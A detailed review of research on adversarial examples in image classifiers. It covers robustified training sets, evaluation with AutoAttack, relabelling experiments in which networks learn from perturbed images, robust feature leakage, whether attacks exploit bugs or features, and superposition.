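A weak attack could have made the 48% accuracy look too high. To check, Ilyas and colleagues tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps, searched over step sizes, and replaced the usual loss with one that compares the correct class's score with the highest other score. Accuracy at a budget of 0.25 never fell by more than two percentage points and levelled off at 48.27%.

Three years later, *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) reported that the accuracy of four networks trained on the published robustified set collapsed under AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four attacks. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly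 under all four attacks. The accuracies below are in per cent, with ℓ2 budgets of 128/255 (about 0.5) and 64/255 (about 0.25).

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps, ε ≈ 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 65.25 | 63.73 | 0.47 | 10.42 |
| AlexNet | 57.07 | 26.58 | 0.62 | 8.11 |
| VGG11 | 68.41 | 47.49 | 6.94 | 26.33 |
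| ResNet20 | 72.36 | 35.71 | 0.19 | 7.21 |

They found the same on their own robustified set, which they made with a network they had adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ budget. At 8/255, the three-layer network's accuracy was 52.91% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Tsilivis and colleagues blame overconfidence. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for class scores *z* and correct class *y* is

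$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

When the correct score is far ahead of the rest, this loss and its gradient are close to zero, and PGD has almost nothing to follow. One part of AutoAttack avoids the problem with the loss

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} ,$$

in which the denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest score. Take three classes with scores of 3, 1 and 0, of which the first is correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.17 and the DLR loss is −0.67. If a network multiplies all its scores by ten, its answers stay the same and its class boundaries don't move. But the cross-entropy loss on this image falls to about 0.000000002, while the DLR loss is still −0.67.

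The separate results of AutoAttack's components fit this explanation. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the three-layer network trained on the published set had an accuracy of 60.02% under the cross-entropy attack, 0.00% under the DLR attack, and 0.07% under the attack that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack should not do better than the cross-entropy attack, which uses gradients, unless those gradients are misleading.

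However, overconfidence cannot easily explain the original result. Ilyas and colleagues' network also withstood attacks using the alternative loss −*z_y* + max *z_i*, whose gradient does not vanish when the correct score is far ahead. The disagreement is partly about training, since Ilyas and colleagues used data augmentation (randomly varying the training images, for example by shifting or mirroring them) and Tsilivis and colleagues did not.

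Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured how much this matters. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a robustified set that they had built with an ℓ2-trained network, and tested them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Data augmentation | Unaltered images | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82 | 8.24 | 4.27 |
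| Mirroring | 79.77 | 14.23 | 8.45 |
| Shifted crops | 80.27 | 18.83 | 12.47 |
| Mirroring and crops | 81.79 | 19.49 | 12.37 |
| Mirroring, crops and colour changes | 82.51 | 20.76 | 12.76 |

With augmentation, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack is close to the original 21.85%, although the attack is much stronger than the one used in 2019. The modest 2019 figure was therefore about right, and the collapse to near zero is specific to a particular training method.

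Li and colleagues do not establish why augmentation has such a large effect. Tsilivis and colleagues observed that resistance to PGD appeared only after a network had fitted its training images perfectly. After that point, further training mostly inflates the network's scores. Augmentation makes a perfect fit harder to reach. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues, and chose their learning rates by accuracy under simple attacks. Choosing learning rates this way favours networks on which PGD fails for reasons other than robustness.

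Li and colleagues nevertheless call the robustness of such networks false, partly because of the ℓ∞ results and partly because it nearly vanished when they used the images for other learning tasks. The ℓ∞ test allows larger changes than the source network was trained to resist. A change of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.87, well above the training budget of 0.5. But training the source network against ℓ∞ changes instead did not help, as networks trained on the resulting images had an accuracy of only 3.52% in the same test.

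### Why robustness fades at larger budgets

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ budgets and 100 steps of PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes. Their network trained on a robustified set classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly, 42.2% at a budget of 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 61.6% at 8/255. A network trained on the control set classified 81.5% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy at 3/255 was 3.4%, about the same as that of a network given standard training on the original images. These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so the true accuracies under attack may be lower.

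Li and colleagues concluded that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness, and that some of the weakness comes from the network rather than the images. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each perturbation also shifts the predictions of separately trained networks, since a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network should not transfer to others. At a budget of 8/255, only 9.6% of the perturbations against the network trained on the robustified set left the other networks' predictions almost unchanged, so most of them changed features that other networks also use. At 3/255 the share was 40.3%, so quirks could explain more of the perturbations at small budgets.

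They then repeated the construction, using this network as the source of the features. The new images looked like their starting images, as in the control set, rather than like the target's class. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. They compared the images by eye, but the result agrees with the measurements on other networks.

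On their account, the missing robustness shows that a training set cannot force a network to use robust features, and is not evidence that those features are insufficient. A training set contains only images and labels, and each network learns its own functions to connect them. Many functions can agree on all the robustified images but respond very differently to a small change in a photograph. Unlike standard training on any set of images, adversarial training penalises functions that are sensitive to such changes.

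### Other training sets designed for robustness

Tsilivis and colleagues had set out to build a robust training set without an adversarially trained network. They used kernel regression, a method that predicts the class of a new image from its similarity to the training images:

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y .$$

Here *X* and *Y* are the training images and labels, and *K* measures similarity. Because this formula gives the trained classifier directly, the researchers could calculate how each training pixel affects the error under attack and adjust 40,000 training images to lower it. A three-layer network trained on the adjusted images had 67.03% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, more than double the 31.49% that the same design reached with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network still had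 26.18%.

More recent attempts use dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial images per class. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) claims that standard training on its distilled images is enough for networks to gain robustness. A survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), calls adversarial robustness relatively unexplored in this field. According to the survey, the benchmark *DD-RobustBench* (2024) found that networks trained on very small distilled sets can be more robust than networks trained on the original data, but that this advantage shrinks with more images per class.

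Accuracies under attack remain low. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) reports accuracies between 7.3% and 10.2% on CIFAR-10 under one of its attacks, for sets of 1 to 50 images per class, and describes them as improvements of 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

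## Can a classifier learn CIFAR-10 from non-robust features alone?

Ilyas and colleagues built the robustified set to remove non-robust features from a network's training data. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which only non-robust features predict the right answer. A new network trained on photographs whose labels look wrong to a person still classifies ordinary photographs far better than chance.

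### The relabelling experiment

The procedure uses a standard network, the source network, to make training images for a new one:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard training.
2. For each training image, pick a target class *t*.
3. Perturb the image with PGD so that the source network's loss for class *t* falls as low as possible. The attack takes 100 steps of ℓ2 length 0.1 and keeps the total change within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
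4. Store the perturbed image with the label *t*.
5. Train a new network on the stored images with standard training, and test it on the untouched test images with their correct labels.

For example, a photograph of a dog with the target "cat" still looks like a dog after step 3 because the budget is so small, but the source network now confidently classifies it as a cat. The new network receives this picture with the label "cat", and training adjusts the network until it gives that answer.

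The choice of targets affects what the new network can learn from such pictures. In one relabelled set, D_rand, the experimenters draw each target at random from all ten classes, including the image's own, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label. The 5,000 dogs in the training set end up with roughly 500 of each label, so looking like a dog gives no clue to the label. The images labelled "cat" share only a perturbation towards "cat". If that perturbation exploits a quirk of the source network, the new network will learn the quirk and fail on ordinary cats, but if it adds a pattern that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats, the new network should recognise some of them.

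In the other set, D_det, each image gets the label of the class after its own in the CIFAR-10 list. Airplanes are labelled "automobile", birds "cat", and trucks, the last class, "airplane". The dog in the example is now labelled "frog". This is the stricter test because the visible features predict these wrong labels. Every image labelled "cat" shows a bird, for example, so a network could learn to label anything with a beak and wings "cat". A network that learned such a rule for every class would fit the training set perfectly but get nearly every ordinary test image wrong.

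In the worked example with a hundred weak features, suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.6 towards the opposite label and then assigns that label. The average of the weak features then matches the new label 99.9% of the time, while feature 1 matches it only 5%. A new classifier can fit these data by following the average or by taking the opposite of feature 1. On untouched data, the first rule is right 99.9% of the time and the second 5%, so this accuracy shows which rule the classifier learned.

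Ilyas and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, on unmodified test images. The last column is for their nine groups of ImageNet classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets (D_rand) | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed targets (D_det) | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that followed the visible features of D_det would score even less, so the 43.7% must come from the perturbations. The gap of almost 20 points between the two relabelled sets is harder to interpret, because the training settings also differed. The network for D_rand used data augmentation and a learning rate of 0.01, while the one for D_det used no augmentation and a rate of 0.1.

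Ilyas and colleagues chose these settings by searching over several combinations, so they may have tuned the networks to the CIFAR-10 test set. To check, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers had collected to imitate the original test set. The network trained on D_det scored 44% and the one trained on D_rand scored 55%, so tuning cannot explain the main result.

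They also repeated both versions with an adversarially trained source network. A change of this size usually doesn't alter such a network's prediction, so it adds little non-robust evidence for the target class. Networks trained on the resulting images scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets. The attack and labelling scheme were unchanged, so the earlier success depended on which features the source network responds to.

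With fixed targets, one can also count how often the new network gives the shifted label, such as "cat" for an ordinary bird. When the source network was adversarially trained, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images, so it had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. With a standard source network, it gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of test images and the correct label for 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks can learn non-robust features under standard training even when robust features would also predict the training labels.

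That conclusion holds for D_det but applies only partly to ordinary photographs. PGD lowers the loss for the target class as far as the budget allows, so it may make that class's non-robust features stronger and more regular than they are in natural images. A network that favors these features when trained on D_det may not give them the same weight when trained on unaltered images.

### Leakage of robust features

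A perturbation might also change robust features slightly. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the new network could be learning from these slight changes, in which case its success would not be evidence that a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a feature that is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If a perturbation within the budget can shift it by only 0.1, the feature is robust. Under random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them and is useless. The perturbation towards "cat" then adds 0.1 to each, which raises the average to 0.1, while the average among pictures labelled "dog" falls to −0.1. A simple classifier that picks up this slight difference gives the feature a positive weight and therefore classifies every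 ordinary picture correctly.

Fixed labels prevent this. Every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, with a value of −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, with a value of 0.9. The classifier therefore learns a negative weight and misclassifies every ordinary picture.

Goh measured the leak with linear features, whose robustness can be calculated without searching for attacks. Ten of these features, one per class, came from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10. Goh then trained a linear classifier on only these ten feature values for each relabelled image and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

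With random targets this classifier reached 23.5%, which Goh describes as "out of 88%". Goh tested on CIFAR-10, so the proper comparison is with the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for that dataset. Goh does not say where the 88% comes from, but it is probably from the wrong column of the table by Ilyas and colleagues, which gives 87.9% for random targets on the ImageNet groups. Guessing would score 10%, so the ten robust features recover 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter.

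Goh calls this a weak lower bound because features from a robust deep network might recover more. But Goh certified the features for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half the budget used for the perturbations. Some of these features might be non-robust at the full budget, in which case their contribution would not strictly be leakage.

With fixed targets, the same method gave 6.81%, compared with 44% for the full network. A result below chance is expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh found no evidence of leakage here and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on D_det.

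Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and replied that it was one of their main reasons for building D_det. They still regard D_rand as evidence that PGD changes real features of the data and that networks can learn from images whose labels make no sense to people, but they rely on D_det for the stronger claim that non-robust features suffice for classification. This division is fair, so the 43.7% accuracy from D_det is a better guide than the 63.3% from D_rand to what non-robust features alone can achieve in this experiment.

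*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) questions another part of the interpretation, that the useful patterns mean nothing to people. It proposes that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and offers this as a partial explanation of why networks learn from relabelled images. If so, non-robust features can be comprehensible to people. The formal definition still holds, because an attacker may be able to reverse a faint pattern whether or not a person would recognise it in isolation.

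### Replications

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the work, and three of the six published comments dealt with this experiment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently reimplemented it. None of the commenters reported a failed replication, and Nakkiran found that the effect appeared easily under many variations.

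Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ResNet-18 networks and fixed targets, with larger perturbation budgets than the original and only 10 PGD steps. The table compares the results as percentages of test images. "Shifted label" means that the network predicted the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible features of its training images.

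| Experiment | Budget | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard source network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained source network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, standard source network | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, standard source network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |

Both of Nakkiran's networks gave the correct label much more often than chance, so the basic effect does not depend on one laboratory's code or one choice of budget. The preference for non-robust features is less stable, since under the ℓ∞ attack the new network followed the visible features more often than the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust information, the new network would still rely mainly on the visible features. By that reasoning, the ℓ∞ attack seems to have added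 only a small amount. The experiments differ in network, budget and number of steps, so we cannot tell which matters most.

Nakkiran also derived a way to sabotage a training set from the original result. The names of the classes are arbitrary, so an attacker can leave every label correct and perturb the images instead. Each cat is perturbed towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", each bird is perturbed towards "cat" but keeps the label "bird", and so on. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, someone checking the training set by eye would find nothing wrong. A network that learns from the perturbations will associate the non-robust features of deer with the label "cat" and those of cats with the label "bird". The 43.7% for D_det implies that the attack could make a network give a systematically wrong label to 43.7% of ordinary test images.

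### Learning from other wrong labels

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it then classified 63.1% of test images correctly. This network labelled all 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set, more than the network trained on D_det.

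The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then used it to label FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. It might label a dress as an "8", for example. A new network trained on the clothing images with these digit labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace matched the brightness statistics of the clothing images to those of the digits.

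Wallace concludes that all these cases are forms of distillation. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about what that network has learned, which a new network can partly recover. On this reading, the perturbations in the relabelling experiment are one of several ways to transmit that information.

To illustrate the idea, Wallace gave 32 random points in a plane random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, then gave 23 of the 32 original points their original label. Since those labels were random, the second network must have recovered part of an arbitrary boundary. This shows that adversarial examples can transmit information unrelated to useful features. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised, whereas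 Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that neither network had seen, where a memorised boundary would be of little help.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the experiment with mistaken labels in terms of features. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this image learns to associate green with "frog", which helps it classify ordinary pictures of frogs. The first network thus passes on a useful feature, as their hypothesis requires. They add that consistent labels on a modest number of points can determine a linear classifier but not a deep network, which has far more parameters than training images. Nakkiran's experiment with perturbations designed not to transfer supports their explanation. The source network's predictions matched the labels there too, but the new network did not learn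 to classify ordinary images.

Wallace's description of the process as distillation is compatible with the feature explanation. But Wallace's experiments show that successful training on wrong labels does not by itself establish that the learned features are non-robust. A green background, for example, is easy to see, and a small perturbation cannot remove it. Only the construction of D_det, with its small perturbation budget and misleading visible features, supports the conclusion that the features are non-robust.

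Distillation also limits what the relabelling experiment shows about learning from non-robust features alone. The source network learned the non-robust features from 50,000 correctly labelled photographs, which also contained robust features. The experiment shows that a network can classify photographs with non-robust features once another network has singled them out, but it doesn't test whether a network could discover them without the help of robust features.

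### Theories of learning from perturbations

The experiments do not explain why a perturbation contains enough information about a class to teach another network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers an explanation that does not rely on non-robust features. Like Tanay and Griffin, it treats natural images as lying on a thin sheet. In its two-class example, the boundary between cats and guacamoles runs close to the sheet, passing slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamoles. The classifier labels everything above the boundary a cat.

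An attack pushes a cat down through the boundary or a guacamole up through it. The relabelled training set then contains lowered cats labelled "guacamole" and raised guacamoles labelled "cat". These points form their own warped sheet, and the new network's boundary again stays close to its training points, passing above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. The original cats lie above this boundary, so the new network classifies them correctly.

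This picture explains the two-class case without assuming that the upward direction carries any information about cats in nature. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In the two-class case, an image that is not a guacamole can only be a cat. But a CIFAR-10 network that has learned "a lowered dog is a frog" still has to choose among nine other labels for an untouched dog, and the picture by itself does not explain why it should choose "dog".

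Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, give a mathematical account that supports the feature explanation. They study a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose training images are nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal means that the inner product ⟨*x*, *z*⟩ of two images, which one gets by multiplying matching values and adding up, is zero. An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that after long training, such a network's answer on a new image *z* is the sign of

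$$f(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle ,$$

where the *xₙ* are the training images, the *yₙ* their labels and the *λₙ* positive weights. In other words, the network compares *z* with every training image and lets each vote for its own class. The most effective perturbation towards a target *tₙ* within an ℓ2 budget of ε follows directly:

$$\eta_n=\epsilon\,t_n\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

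This perturbation is, up to sign and length, the sum of all training images of one class minus the sum of all those of the other. Every training image contributes slightly to it, even though it may look like noise.

Now a new network trains on the images *xₙ* + *ηₙ* with the labels *tₙ*. Under the same theorem, its answer is the sign of

$$g(z)=\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

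with new positive weights *λ′ₙ*. The first term comes from the wrongly labelled images. The second comes from the perturbations and is the old network's function *f*, multiplied by a positive number. The perturbations reinforce each other because the target enters twice, once as the sign of the perturbation and once as the label, and *tₙ* × *tₙ* is always 1.

When the targets are random, the votes in the first term largely cancel. Kumano and colleagues show that for a test image weakly similar to all *N* training images, the second term exceeds the first by a factor that grows as √*N*. With enough images, the new network therefore agrees with the old one, although nearly half of its training labels are wrong. But the wrong labels may prevail for inputs that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

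The formula also helps to explain why fixed targets are harder. If every label flips, so that *tₙ* = −*yₙ*, and all the weights are equal, the first term becomes a negative multiple of *f*. The two terms then pull in opposite directions, and adding them up shows that the new network answers correctly only if

$$\epsilon>\frac{1}{N}\Big\|\sum_n y_n x_n\Big\| .$$

When the two classes are equally common, the right-hand side is half the distance between their average images. An attacker has to move the average image of a class by the same amount to reach the midpoint, where its link to the class disappears. In this simple case, the new network learns the correct classes from flipped labels exactly when the feature it learns from is non-robust.

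Kumano and colleagues prove their main theorem only for random targets. They treat flipped targets in an appendix, where they assume that standard networks concentrate on non-robust features, and they do not examine whether the perturbations in their main results are robust or non-robust. Their theory explains how perturbations can carry information about the classes, but it does not independently prove the claim that D_det tests.

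They also extend the theory to perturbations of only a few pixels and to training sets that add the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Using noise rules out one accidental source of information, since a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" may have a horse in the background. In theory, a network trained only on perturbed noise can learn to classify natural images.

CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the proof's conditions. The proof needs training images that are nearly orthogonal, in a sense that implies no image is a weighted sum of the others. At most 3,072 images can satisfy this, because each image has 3,072 values, but just two classes of CIFAR-10 have 10,000 training images. The budget also has to shrink as the number of images grows.

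Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki removed these restrictions later in 2024, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result holds for any training images, perturbation budget and length of training, and it covers ordinary gradient-based perturbations. But it requires a hidden layer so wide that most of its units hardly change their behaviour during training. Under this condition, a perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images plus a small remainder. A training image gets more weight when more hidden units respond to both it and the image under attack.

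The necessary width grows with the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 that square is over nine million, before accounting for the length of training and some constants. The result covers only two classes, random targets and networks with a single hidden layer. For deep networks with ten classes and fixed targets, the evidence is still experimental.

### Transfer and shared features

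Ilyas and colleagues also used D_det to test their explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on unmodified test images. A design that scores well on this test must be able to learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of the same five designs, trained on ordinary images.

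The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned better from D_det. The same relation appeared when Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the other network predicted the target class. This stricter test matters because a network can misclassify a perturbed image for many reasons, but it will seldom predict the target class unless it responds to the perturbation much as the ResNet-50 does.

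Five designs are a small sample, and designs that resemble the ResNet-50 could have more in common with it than the features they use. Still, shared quirks do not easily explain the accuracy on unmodified photographs, because a quirk unrelated to the class would not help a model classify them.

Nakkiran's replication fits the same pattern. Standard PGD perturbations under the ℓ2 budget made a newly trained ResNet-18 predict the target class 82.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% under the ℓ∞ budget. Networks also learned more from the ℓ2 perturbations, classifying 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the ℓ∞ perturbations. Nakkiran also built perturbations to avoid transfer, and a new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that these perturbations lie close to the trend line of the five designs.

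## Do all adversarial perturbations act through features of the data?

Networks can learn from relabelled pictures because ordinary attacks add useful patterns to an image. But an attack can also succeed without adding such patterns, by exploiting a fault in one particular network. Researchers call such a fault a bug. The perturbations that Nakkiran built to avoid transfer to other networks are the clearest examples.

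### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. One of them, *f*, was the network to attack, and the other ten, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, helped to steer the attack. To push an image *x* of class *y* towards a target class *t*, the attack takes PGD steps that lower

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y) .$$

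The first term falls when the attacked network *f* predicts *t*, and the sum falls when the ten other networks predict the correct class, so the attack has to find a change to the image that changes *f*'s prediction but not theirs.

Such changes exist for almost every image. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained twelfth network predict the target only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 99.3% and 1.7%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. With the ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. With the ℓ2 perturbations, the figures were 2.8% and 70.8%. In both cases, the new network had therefore learned from the visible features.

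These low accuracies do not quite prove that the perturbations contain no features. The second part of the loss rewards changes that make the helpers more certain of the original class, so it may add non-robust dog features to a dog that then gets the label "frog". A network could learn to associate those features with frogs, which would also lower its accuracy. Crawford and colleagues also tried random targets, which make features of the original class unrelated to the label. Their network reached 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. The perturbations therefore contained almost no usable evidence for the target class.

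Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that contains no fragile patterns, though training on it can still produce bugs. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on these images. When a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that fitting the wrong labels forces the network to change its prediction sharply between almost identical images.

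Ilyas and colleagues wrote in their abstract that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features", which many readers took to exclude bugs. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never meant to exclude bugs, and pointed to earlier proofs that overfitting and high dimension can also cause vulnerability. They argue that fixing bugs will not make a network robust as long as it relies on non-robust features. Nakkiran reached a compatible conclusion, that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

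The larger disagreement is about how to define a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because it counts any function as a feature. For every robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all natural images but changes wildly at inputs between those images. If a network is accurate but easy to fool, its own score for "cat" is such a function, whatever the cause of its weakness. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts every bug as a non-robust feature. Separating bugs from features requires evidence from outside the attacked network, such as the responses of other networks.

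### How often does an ordinary attack find a bug?

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues turned this idea into the measure that they also used on the robustified set. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights. They assume that all these networks learn the same patterns from the data, so a perturbation that uses those patterns should also change the average prediction of the other four, *f̃*. For an image *x* of class *y* and its perturbed version *x′* with target *t*, they compute

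$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}} .$$

*JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities. The denominator is the average distance between natural images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the four networks' predictions differ as much between the original dog and the perturbed dog as they do, on average, between a real dog and a real frog. A value near 0 means that the perturbation barely changes their predictions, so it counts as a bug.

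Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used PGD with 100 steps, an ℓ∞ budget and a chosen target class. The table gives the percentage of successful perturbations with a value below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds for a bug. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that seeks weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

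| Budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, adversarial | SVHN, standard | SVHN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – | 34.7 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 | – | 1.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with standard training, bugs made up most of the successful perturbations at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. On SVHN their share also fell as the budget grew, but it was still about a tenth at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often needs a smaller change than a feature does, but that PGD tends to find features once the budget allows it. These percentages cover only the perturbations that PGD finds, not all those that exist. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where PGD found almost no bugs, Nakkiran's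 modified attack found non-transferring perturbations for nearly every image.

Crawford and colleagues also say that adversarial training protects against bugs. The SVHN figures support this, but the CIFAR-10 figures are less clear. At 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was much harder to fool, but more than a third of the successful perturbations against it were bugs.

Two further experiments suggest that the measure reflects a real difference. Crawford and colleagues applied the random shifts, small rotations and colour changes used in training to perturbed images. With ordinary PGD perturbations with a budget of 16/255, the network still predicted the target class 95.1% of the time. With perturbations built to avoid transfer, the network returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time. A pattern that the network learned from the data should survive changes that the network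 learned to ignore, but the perturbations built to avoid transfer mostly did not.

In the other experiment, training with SAM reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but did not make the learned features more robust. To change those features enough to fool a network, an attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.38 with either standard training or SAM, and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM's effect on bugs alone is good evidence that bugs and fragile features have different causes.

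The exact shares are less certain. Crawford and colleagues accept that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that even perturbations designed to avoid features may contain some. The measure is also based only on predictions. If the four other networks classify an image with very high confidence, a small change to a shared feature may barely move their probabilities, and the measure would count the perturbation as a bug. This error is most likely at small budgets, where the measure counts the most bugs. The measure could also count a bug as a feature, because networks with the same design and training data may share a fault unrelated to the classes.

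### Superposition

A third explanation is superposition, in which the perturbation exploits how a network stores its features. Many researchers believe that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' values. A layer with *d* units can have at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than *d* features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature changes the values the network computes for others.

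Suppose a layer has two units and represents "fur" by the direction (1, 0) and "grass" by (0.6, 0.8). The network reads a feature by taking the inner product of the layer's values with that feature's direction. A picture with grass at strength 0.5 and no fur produces the values (0.3, 0.4), so the network reads grass as 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 and fur as 0.3. Increasing grass by another 0.5 raises the fur reading to 0.6, although the picture still has no fur. Placing the two directions at right angles would prevent this, but with a third feature some overlap is unavoidable.

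In general, if feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ* of length 1, the reading of feature *j* is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle .$$

The interference in a feature's reading is the sum of the contributions from other features. On ordinary images it stays small because most features are absent from any one image, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. An attacker can make the interference large by slightly activating many features, each in the direction that raises the same reading.

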